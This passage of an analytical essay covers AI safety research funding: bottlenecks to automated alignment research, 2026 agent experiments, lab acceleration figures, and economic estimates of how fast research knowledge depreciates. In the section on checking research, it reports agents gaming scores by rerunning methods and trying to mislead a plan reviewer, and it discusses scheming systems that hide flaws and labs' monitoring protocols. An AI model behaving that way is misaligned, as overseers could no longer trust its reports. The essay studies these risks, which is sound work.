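Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, also describes the period when this kind of work is possible, in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but not yet capable of overpowering humanity despite its precautions. Money saved for automated research has to be spent in that period.

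### How slow steps limit the whole

Suppose a research project takes ten months. AI can do six months of the work ten times faster, and the other four months stay as they are. The project then takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 months, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Here p is 0.6 and k is 10. If AI did its part instantly, the other four months would remain, so the project could never run more than 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

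| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Even if AI makes some research steps instant, researchers can make ten years of progress in one year only if the remaining steps take at most a tenth of today's research time. If the steps that AI doesn't speed up take 40% of that time, and AI does the rest ten times faster, Soares's 25-year chain still takes 11.5 years.

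Training runs are likely to be one slow step. An AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but training the model may then take days or weeks. More chips can shorten a run only up to a point, and safety researchers have to compete for them.

Human checking is another. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. Checking what AI agents have done is harder still to scale. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

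Researchers also have to wait to see how deployed systems behave. Finding out what an AI does after three months of working with real customers takes three months. Running many copies helps them find rare failures sooner, but not failures that take months to develop.

The slow share is not fixed, because people reorganise their work around whatever holds them up. They can replace a long training run with a short one on a small model, or review only the riskiest code. The amount of code a company produces is a clue to how much of this is happening. One reader, discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, supposed that coding takes half of researchers' time and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of useful code. If output rises much more than that, either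 the other work has become faster too or much of the extra code adds little.

### What automated researchers did in 2026

Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives false answers to agree with a user. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read past research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared its score with the others.

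A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. This share was averaged over three to five tests in a way that rewarded improvement on all of them. The evaluators rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents.

On all ten failures, the best method improved the model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

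Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. But the ability to make so many attempts is a large part of the case for automation. Running five agents for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs about $960, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

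In a further test, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, which was closer to what OpenAI had planned in 2023. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, and nobody knows how the model would have done on other failures.

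An earlier experiment at Anthropic had a similar outcome. Nine agents spent a total of 800 hours, at a cost of $18,000, researching how to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. The Next Web reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap the experiment measured, while two human researchers closed 23%.

Agents did much worse at research that had no ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then graded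 the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of hours of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to fail at the engineering. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible, and similar to the ones the authors had started with.

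The agents failed at deciding what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They left more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

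A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same mistakes, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence is still limited. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the graders knew an AI had written them, and the original authors had taken months rather than six days. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its use for advanced AI research. The team's core members disclosed that they were already sceptical of imminent runaway self-improvement.

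These experiments support Carlsmith's decision to begin with empirical work, because automated researchers are useful now where people have already decided what to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the company's own work, Claude is likewise strong at carrying out experiments that people have specified but has large gaps in choosing goals. Much of the hardest safety research is deciding what would count as success.

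### How much faster AI research has become

Experiments on single projects do not show how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

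The share of work that AI leads is different from the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Close collaboration on the other 74% could speed it up much more. The 26% is also a rough figure, because Anthropic built the index from internal records and used its own models to rate them.

As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its estimate that month was at least 1.5 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure in November, after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a broad index of capabilities 1.9 times as fast as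 before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold that is met when AI research runs twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in its investigation. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

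Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The bottleneck formula is one way to reconcile this with the 1.9. If AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.9 times faster. This is only an illustration, since people often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a faster rise on a capability index is not exactly the same as faster research.

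METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop capabilities from progressing. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions match his own and that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

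Later the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure. All of these figures concern capabilities, and nobody has published a comparable figure for how much faster safety research has become.

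### When capability research speeds up too

A faster pace of safety research helps less if dangerous capabilities also arrive sooner. Let W be the length of the period in which AI is good enough to do safety research but not yet too dangerous, measured in years at today's pace of capability progress. If AI makes capability research c times faster, the period lasts only W/c calendar years. If it makes safety research s times faster, the progress made in that period, measured in years of today's safety research, is

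W × s / c

Suppose W is three years and both kinds of research become ten times faster. Safety research would then make ten years of progress per calendar year, but the period would last less than four months, so the total would be three years' worth, the same as without acceleration. Whether acceleration increases total safety progress therefore depends on the ratio of s to c, not on s alone.

Soares's example, with a 25-year safety project and AGI 26 years away, shows how much the relative speed of safety and capability research matters. If AI makes both 2.2 times faster, the project finishes in 11.5 years, before AGI arrives in 12. But if AI can speed up 80% of capability research and only 60% of safety research, AGI arrives in just over seven years and the project finishes about four years too late.

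Safety research probably has the larger slow share. In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capability research by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to align it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each idea needed only about half an hour of training, whereas some dangerous behaviour may appear only during work that lasts for days.

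*Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that much alignment work consists of writing code, running experiments and preparing data. AI tools that speed up these tasks for capability researchers should speed them up for safety researchers too.

Companies can also change the ratio by moving resources. Mint reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research. If the pace of each kind of research grows with the square root of its computing power, raising safety's share from 6% to 24% would double the pace of safety research. The pace of capability research would fall by only about 10%, assuming it uses all the rest, so the ratio would more than double. A company can make this change quickly if it already has useful safety experiments to run, but competition gives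 it a reason to keep the computing power on capability research.

### Checking research by systems that people do not trust

If a company does not know whether an AI is safe, it cannot simply trust that AI's research on making the next one safe. A scheming system could hide a flaw in a training method or report that a dangerous model had passed its tests.

The research could also go wrong without any sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that some alignment tasks have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. Automated research on them could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI reviewers notice. They distinguish this from failing to find a solution, because researchers who know they have failed can stop, while undetected errors lead researchers to deploy the next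 system with false confidence.

Such errors can accumulate if each generation of AI helps to align the next. If each generation has a 5% chance of a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is about 40%. Using more copies of the same model does not necessarily reduce this risk, because the copies tend to miss the same errors.

But people do not have to repeat every piece of research to check it. If a person can check in one day research that would take ten days to produce, human checking allows research to run up to ten times faster. Some checks are also easy to automate. On a test that supplied the original code and data, AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always in 2025. This kind of check can catch a result that the code does not produce, but not an experiment that measured the wrong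 thing.

Carlsmith suggests examining how an AI produced its research as well as the research itself. Chen and colleagues did some of this by having AI monitors read the agents' code and reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent ran the same method again, hoping to score better by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

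Checking by AI reviewers is hard to validate because a fair test needs research whose quality people have already established. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' drafts, but all of the drafts were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected good papers too.

### What to fund before automated research arrives

Even someone who expects AI to do most of the work should therefore spend some money early to make that work possible to check. The bottleneck formula gives a sense of how much this is worth. If 40% of safety research is slow and AI does the rest ten times faster, making the AI ten times faster again raises the overall speed-up from 2.2 to only 2.5. Halving the slow share to 20% instead raises it to 3.6. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make AI faster, but much weaker ones to speed up the checking of safety research.

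Tests of dangerous behaviour are a clear example. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could improve only what somebody had already found a way to measure, and methods they optimised against a single test did not generalise. Each failure needs several good tests and a hidden one. Chen and colleagues propose tools that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which would let automated researchers start working on the failure sooner.

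They also propose training a system to forecast which rare failures the next generation of models will have, using records of how earlier generations behaved. Those records accumulate only as companies release new models. A laboratory that did not keep them cannot buy them later, so this work has to start early even though it may cost little.

Early funding can also pay for collections of research with known errors and for training people to find such errors. Testing human and AI reviewers on these collections would show how often they miss an error before anyone has to rely on their reviews. Experienced reviewers take years to train, and they may be scarce when AI systems begin to produce more research than people can read.

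Ordinary safety research done now may still help automated researchers later. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' survey of past research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%. Each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from, however, did not improve their results. So new training methods for failures researchers can already measure are among the easiest work to leave until later.

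Conceptual research is harder to postpone because automated researchers have not yet shown they can do it and, even if they do, people may not be able to check the results quickly. But if it needs as few people as the long pieces in Soares's example, a funder could pay for it now and still save most of the money for AI researchers.

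## How fast research knowledge loses value: estimates from business R&D

Economists have spent decades trying to estimate d, the depreciation rate, for business research and development (R&D), mainly to learn how much R&D adds to productivity. They have not estimated it for safety research. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over the periods a planner considers.

| Depreciation rate (d) | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Time to lose half |
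|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 34 years |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 14 years |
| 15% | 20% | 4% | 4.3 years |
| 25% | 6% | 0.3% | 2.4 years |
| 40% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% | 1.4 years |

Published estimates span the full range in this table and extend beyond it at both ends. For pharmaceutical research alone, they run from below zero to 100% a year. A negative rate would mean that research becomes more valuable with age.

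### The perpetual inventory method and the customary 15%

Productivity economists calculate a knowledge stock the same way the ten-year example did for safety knowledge, by adding each year's R&D spending to what is left of the previous stock. They call this the perpetual inventory method. A company that starts the year with $100 million of knowledge, loses 15% of it and spends $20 million on research ends the year with $105 million. US government statisticians include spending on failed projects because they reason that failures also teach something useful.

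Most studies set d at 15%. Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, traces this to the economist Zvi Griliches, who settled on the figure in his own work. It became customary because the choice barely affected what he and his colleagues wanted to know. If yearly R&D spending, R, grows at a steady rate g, the stock is approximately

K = R / (g + d)

If a company's research spending grows 5% a year, its knowledge stock K is ten times its yearly spending when knowledge loses value at a yearly rate d of 5%, and five times when d is 15%. Raising d from 5% to 15% therefore halves K in every year, which leaves its percentage changes the same. Economists were using those percentage changes to estimate how much output rises when K rises by one percent.

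Safety planners can't ignore d in this way. They need to know how much protection will be left after a lapse in funding, or when a danger arrives in 20 years, and that depends directly on d. The long use of 15% is therefore not evidence that the figure is right, even for business.

The rate d at which knowledge loses value is hard to observe because companies rarely sell their knowledge, so it has no market price, and because they change their research budgets slowly. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on R&D and earns $12 million a year from the results. Its accounts would fit a d of 5%, with a stock that settles at $200 million and earns 6 cents per dollar each year, just as well as a d of 15%, with a stock of $67 million that earns 18 cents per dollar.

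If the company stopped all research for a few years, an economist could tell them apart by how quickly its earnings fell. Companies seldom do this. In Hall's data on US manufacturers, the variance of R&D growth within companies was only about 4% of the variance in the level of R&D. Economists have therefore had to look for indirect clues.

### Patents that owners stop paying for

In many countries, patent owners must pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, and the fee rises as the patent ages. An owner who stops paying has presumably decided that the patent no longer earns enough to cover the fee. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used these renewal decisions to produce what they believed was the first explicit estimate of how fast the revenue from research declines.

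Their data came from the 1930s and gave the share of patents of each age that owners renewed in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. (They also had German figures but left them out because the pattern did not fit their simplest model.) If a patent's revenue starts at r and falls at the rate d, while the fee starts at e and rises at the rate g, the owner renews in year t as long as

r × e^(−dt) ≥ e × e^(gt)

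(where the e raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant). A few patents are worth a fortune and most are worth little, so Pakes and Schankerman assumed a distribution with this shape. The share of patents still in force then shrinks each year at the rate

β × (g + d)

where β measures how quickly patents become rarer as their value rises.

Renewal data from one country are not enough to estimate β and d separately, but data from two countries with different fee growth are. Fees rose by 14.3% a year in Switzerland and 8.5% in the Netherlands. In the fitted model, the share of patents still in force shrinks by about 22% and 19% a year, respectively. Dividing the difference in shrinkage by the difference in fee growth gives a β of 0.57, which implies a d of 25% a year (95% confidence interval 18% to 36%). Earlier researchers had assumed rates of 4% to 10%.

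Pakes and Schankerman checked their result against a survey of about 35 companies, which considered their R&D "virtually obsolete" after 8 to 11 years. If "virtually obsolete" means earning a tenth of the original revenue, d is between 21% and 29%. If d were 5%, research would still earn 64% of its original revenue after nine years, when companies were calling it obsolete.

The agreement is encouraging, but the main estimate depends on small differences among four countries, in a decade when the Depression may have led owners to drop patents they would otherwise have kept. Later studies of renewals have produced estimates from 2% to 27%. A patent can also lapse while the invention is still useful. In an Australian survey, owners still valued 54% of inventions with lapsed patents at more than 100,000 Australian dollars each.

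### Spending, profits and share prices

Renewals cover only patented research. Other economists have tried to infer d from all of a company's or an industry's R&D. Nadiri and Prucha (1993), in *Estimation of the Depreciation Rate of Physical and R&D Capital*, modelled how much US manufacturing as a whole would spend on its inputs, given its stocks of physical and R&D capital. They estimated the depreciation rates together with the rest of the model and got 12% for R&D and 5.9% for physical capital.

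Hall showed how much the estimated depreciation rate can depend on the method. She assumed that companies invest in R&D until the expected benefit of another dollar equals its cost. Fast depreciation makes a stock of knowledge expensive to maintain, so companies that maintain one must be getting a lot from it. She could therefore infer the depreciation rate from the benefit.

Hall estimated the rate at which R&D loses value in two ways, using the same set of US manufacturers between 1974 and 2003. The rate was near zero or negative when she measured the benefit of R&D by its effect on sales, but between 20% and 40%, depending on the period, when she measured it by how much investors paid for companies with more R&D. One possible explanation is that companies in the 1970s and 1980s expected research to become more productive, so they invested more than its effect on sales at the time could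 justify.

Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, designed a method for statistical agencies, which often have data only on sales and R&D spending. Wendy Li works at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts. In their model, a company keeps adding to its R&D until one more dollar is only just worth spending. Ignoring sales growth and the delay before research pays off, this happens roughly when

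extra profit in the first year = r + d

where r is the return that investors require. If the last dollar of R&D adds 30 cents to the first year's profit and investors require 9%, the dollar breaks even when d is 21%.

Li and Hall applied the full model to ten US industries from 1987 to 2007. They assumed that research takes two years to pay off, close to the average of 1.94 years in a government survey of 6,381 companies. They set both the required return and the most that R&D can add to profit, as a share of sales, at 8.9%. The table shows their main estimates beside a second set, from the same June 2017 draft, that appears to use the same settings.

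| Industry | Main estimate of d | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 11% | 17% |
| Communication equipment | 19% | 17% |
| Semiconductors | 23% | 28% |
| Scientific research services | 30% | 22% |
| Software | 31% | 40% |
| Measuring and medical instruments | 33% | 16% |
| Aerospace | 34% | 20% |
| Computers | 36% | 24% |
| Computer system design | 49% | 26% |
| Motor vehicles | 73% | 28% |

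Most of these rates are above 15%, but they depend heavily on the assumed return. Carmakers and aerospace companies had been making little or no profit, so Li and Hall lowered the assumed return from 8.9% to 1%. This cut the rate from 73% to 12% for motor vehicles and from 34% to 6% for aerospace. The rates fall because companies would pay for research that earns very little each year only if they expected it to last.

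The official rates in the US national accounts vary less, from about 10% for pharmaceuticals to about 40% for computers. Other governments have mostly chosen a single figure. Britain's statistical office surveyed 1,701 companies about how long their R&D stays useful and found a median of six years, but when it asked the same people twice, their two answers differed by 3.9 years on average. It adopted 16% for every industry. The European Union's statistical office recommends assuming a ten-year life where a country has no better information, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 20%.

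### What inventors say their inventions are worth

A more direct method is to ask the people who own the inventions. *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) uses a 2007 survey of Australian inventors who had applied for patents over the previous two decades. The inventors reported how much their invention had earned and the price at which they would sell it. Because the 2,259 inventions differed in age, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe could estimate how the remaining share of value falls over time.

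Suppose a ten-year-old invention has produced sales of $2 million. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe counted 30% of sales as profit, so it has earned $600,000. If the owner would sell it for $2.4 million, its original value was $3 million and 80% of that is left, which is a decline of about 2.2% a year.

Across the sample, inventions lost 8% to 9% of their value a year in the first two years and only 1% to 5% a year after that. The published version, *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (2018), puts the rate at 2% to 7%. Pharmaceutical inventions lost value more slowly than average. Inventions owned by private companies lost about one percentage point a year more than those owned by individuals and public research organisations, which probably face less competition.

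These low rates depend on the owners' asking prices, and people tend to overvalue what they own, especially if they made it. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe calculate that if owners overstated the value of their inventions by half, the true rate would be 2.6% to 3.7% in their preferred models, compared with 1.5% to 2.3% without the correction. The corrected rates are still well below most other estimates.

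The survey's broad price brackets are another weakness. An unlicensed invention that has earned nothing and its owner would give away falls in the $0 to $100,000 bracket for both past sales and current price. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe used each bracket's midpoint, so they counted such an invention as keeping 77% of its original value. When they used patent records to set the value of 189 such inventions to almost zero, the yearly rate of loss hardly changed, although the early loss became larger. But they could do this only for granted patents that had lapsed.

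The table sets the methods side by side.

| Evidence | Source | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Patent renewals, 1930s | Pakes and Schankerman | 25% |
| Inputs used by US manufacturing | Nadiri and Prucha | 12% |
| Effect of R&D on company sales | Hall | Near zero or negative |
| Share prices | Hall | 20% to 40% |
| R&D and sales in ten US industries | Li and Hall | 11% to 73% |
| Inventors' own valuations | de Rassenfosse and Jaffe | 2% to 7% |

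The methods' estimates have not converged as more data has become available. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021), a conference paper on measuring assets such as research and software, describes their results as "very disparate".

### Copying reduces profits but not protection

The main obstacle to using these figures for safety knowledge is that most measure how fast a company's profit from its research fades. Profit can fade because something better comes along and makes the knowledge less useful, which economists call obsolescence, or because rivals copy the idea, which leaves the knowledge as useful as before.

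Suppose a chemical company designs a valve that prevents explosions, and charges more for its equipment as a result. Within five years, every competitor has copied the valve and the company can no longer charge extra. The private depreciation of its research over those five years is 100%. But the valve still works as well as ever, and every chemical plant now has it, so copying has increased the value of the research to society.

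Pakes and Schankerman noted in 1984 that knowledge may lose its social value more slowly than its private value, and de Rassenfosse and Jaffe expect this to be true in general. In her slides *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem*, Hall asks whether national accounts should therefore use a lower depreciation rate than companies would. An official definition she cites counts the "gradual leakage of information to competitors" as a loss in value, but a safety researcher would usually be glad for other laboratories to use their results.

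A company's competitive position also affects the rate. Li found in 2015 that in every US high-technology industry, market leaders' R&D depreciated more slowly than that of the companies behind them. Leaders are probably better at turning old research into profit, since it's unlikely that their scientific results stayed true or useful for longer in every one of these industries.

Patents are meant to prevent copying, so they offer a rough way to see how much of private depreciation comes from it. In one of de Rassenfosse and Jaffe's main models, inventions owned by individuals and public bodies lose 2.6% of their value a year without a patent and 1.2% with one. For private companies, the figures are 4.2% and 2.8%. Patented inventions therefore lose value about a third to a half more slowly, but only where owners believe the patent protects them.

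If copying accounts for a similar share of depreciation elsewhere, the customary 15% would correspond to a social rate of 7.5% to 10%, and the official 40% for computers would correspond to 20% to 27%. This adjustment is crude. The true share could be larger because patents do not prevent all copying. It could be smaller because patents can discourage rivals from developing a replacement, and because patent offices may refuse patents to inventions that already have close competitors and would have lost value quickly anyway.

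Copying should affect estimates for whole industries less, since a rival's gain stays within the industry. If copying caused most of the measured loss in value, these estimates would be clearly lower than those for single companies. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe looked for this pattern in earlier studies and did not find it. Industry estimates range from 1% to 29%, which overlaps almost completely with the range of the other estimates. The errors in all of these methods may be too large for the difference to show.

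### Knowledge about technology that no longer exists

Private depreciation rates can be too low for safety knowledge as well as too high. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe point out that obsolescence may reduce an invention's social value without much effect on its owner's income. Safety knowledge often concerns a particular technology, and it may become useless when people stop using that technology, even if nobody has found a mistake in the knowledge. For example, an inspector's knowledge of the weak points of one reactor design can prevent few accidents after the last such reactor closes.

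Li and Hall's results over time suggest that research loses value faster when technology changes faster. Their estimated rate for semiconductors fell after 2000, when progress in microprocessors slowed. The rate for software fell from the mid-1990s, after Windows on Intel chips became a stable standard that programmers could keep building on. Each estimate uses only five years of data, so the results are noisy, but they give planners a reason to assume a higher d for a danger that changes quickly.

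The perpetual inventory method writes off the same percentage of the knowledge stock every year, but replacing a technology can destroy a lot of knowledge at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a new technology replaces the current one, and that half of all safety knowledge applies only to the current one. The stock loses 10% a year on average, but in any given year it loses either nothing or half.

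Sudden losses are more dangerous than a smooth decline with the same average loss. If the hazard rate is proportional to 1/K², as in the earlier example of a neglected stock, a society whose knowledge declines steadily from 100 units to 75 ends up with 1.8 times its original hazard. A society with an even chance of keeping all 100 units or dropping to 50 faces 2.5 times on average, because halving the stock quadruples the hazard. A planner who expects the technology to change abruptly should therefore prefer knowledge that would still apply afterwards, even if it is somewhat less useful today.

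### Organisations that forget

Knowledge can also disappear when the people who have it leave or stop practising. The best evidence comes from factories, where workers normally need fewer hours per unit as they gain experience. If output stops or slows and the hours per unit rise again, the workforce has probably lost some of its knowledge.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated in 1990 that a yard lost about 25% of its production knowledge every month. At that rate, about 3% would be left after a year without new production. Peter Thompson re-examined the shipyards in 2007 with better data and found that the yards lost knowledge much more slowly.

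C. Lanier Benkard found a lower but still high rate in aircraft production. His 2000 study used records of the labour that went into each Lockheed TriStar, a wide-body passenger jet. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the hours needed for each aircraft rose. Benkard estimated that the company's experience depreciated by about 4% a month, or 39% a year.

These figures describe practical skill in making one product, and much of that skill belonged to workers who could be laid off. Published research is much easier to preserve. An engineer can read a 20-year-old paper on containing pathogens even if its authors have retired, although she may not know which instructions matter most or how to carry them out. The factory rates are therefore more relevant to the capacity to apply safety knowledge, such as trained inspectors and emergency teams, than to the research itself.

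Even organisations do not always forget quickly. Li and Hall report that in separate work on high-technology industries, estimated depreciation was generally much lower for organisational capital, roughly a company's accumulated ways of working, than for R&D. That work used spending on sales and administration as a proxy for investment in organisational capital, and it measured value to the company, not skill. A company that keeps operating can pass its routines from old employees to new ones. The shipyards and Lockheed had to do this while their workforce or production changed sharply.

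### A range for safety knowledge

For a broad collection of written, widely shared safety research, a defensible range for d is about 3% to 25% a year. Both ends involve judgement, because each is a business research rate adjusted for the fact that safety research is valued for protection rather than profit.

The lower end comes from the inventors' valuations, which imply a loss of 2% to 7% a year. Some of that loss comes from copying, which would justify a lower figure for safety. But owners probably overstate what their old inventions are worth, and safety knowledge can become obsolete when the technology changes. A rate much below 3% would mean that more than three quarters of today's safety research will still be useful in ten years and more than half in twenty. That is plausible for basic methods, such as ways to calculate how often independent safeguards fail together, but optimistic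 for a whole field.

The upper end comes from the fastest-moving industries, where official depreciation rates reach about 40%, or 20% to 27% after removing the effect of copying. It is also close to Pakes and Schankerman's estimate of 25%, which is not adjusted for copying. Some safety knowledge loses value faster. Tests written for one model of a machine may be useless once the next one is on sale, and a team's practical skill can fade within months. It is better to treat such knowledge as nearly a flow than to average it into the stock.

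If a model must use a single depreciation rate, about 10% is more reasonable than the customary 15%, because the 15% includes value that firms lose when others copy their research, which doesn't make anyone less safe. Cook and Corlouer's 3% is at the bottom of the range, so early research lasts longer in their model than most of the business evidence supports.

The remaining uncertainty about d is large enough to change decisions. Using the earlier formula with a discount rate of 2% and a hazard rate of 0.1%, a unit of safety knowledge is worth about 20 times its first year of protection if d is 3%, but less than 4 times if d is 25%. This whole range of d is below the roughly 26% at which late spending became better than early spending in the ten-year example, but that figure rests on the assumption that the danger had already begun.

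## Which AI safety work lasts and which must be repeated

A single depreciation rate for safety knowledge hides large differences in how long each kind of work stays useful. An AI company may use one training method on several generations of models, but it has to watch its running systems every day.

Companies usually group safety work by purpose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* uses the headings security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Most of these mix lasting work with work that has to be repeated. Within security, for example, redesigning a network to block outgoing traffic can protect it for years, but someone has to read the security logs every day. The table sorts the work by how long it lasts instead.

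| Kind of work | Examples | What ends the protection | How to model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | Monitoring running systems, security staff, testing each new model | Stopping the work | A flow |
| Knowledge tied to one kind of model | Tests that today's models still fail, monitors that depend on readable reasoning | A new kind of model | A stock with a high d, which may lose a lot of its value at once |
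| Knowledge that carries over | Training methods, ways of designing a fair test, theory | A better method, or the discovery of a mistake | A stock with a low d |

### What upkeep costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the ongoing work of monitoring the company's most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. Simple detectors check all the text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

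The cost of this monitoring grows with use. If the overhead stays at 20%, a company that runs twice as much AI pays twice as much for monitoring, even if the danger from each action is the same.

Testing is also repeated. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

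The work behind such a document includes reviewing training data, repeatedly attacking OpenAI's own sandboxes (isolated environments in which a model can run code) to find gaps, and running live alerts that can pause training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that a colleague must write a dissenting report on each safety case and that every senior reviewer can veto the training run. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

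Most of this work must be repeated for each new model. Investigations of serious incidents are an exception, because other laboratories could use the findings for years. OpenAI says developers should publish those findings.

Anthropic's spending in 2026 also went to both lasting work and work that must be repeated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in April. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the goals for returning to their old jobs.

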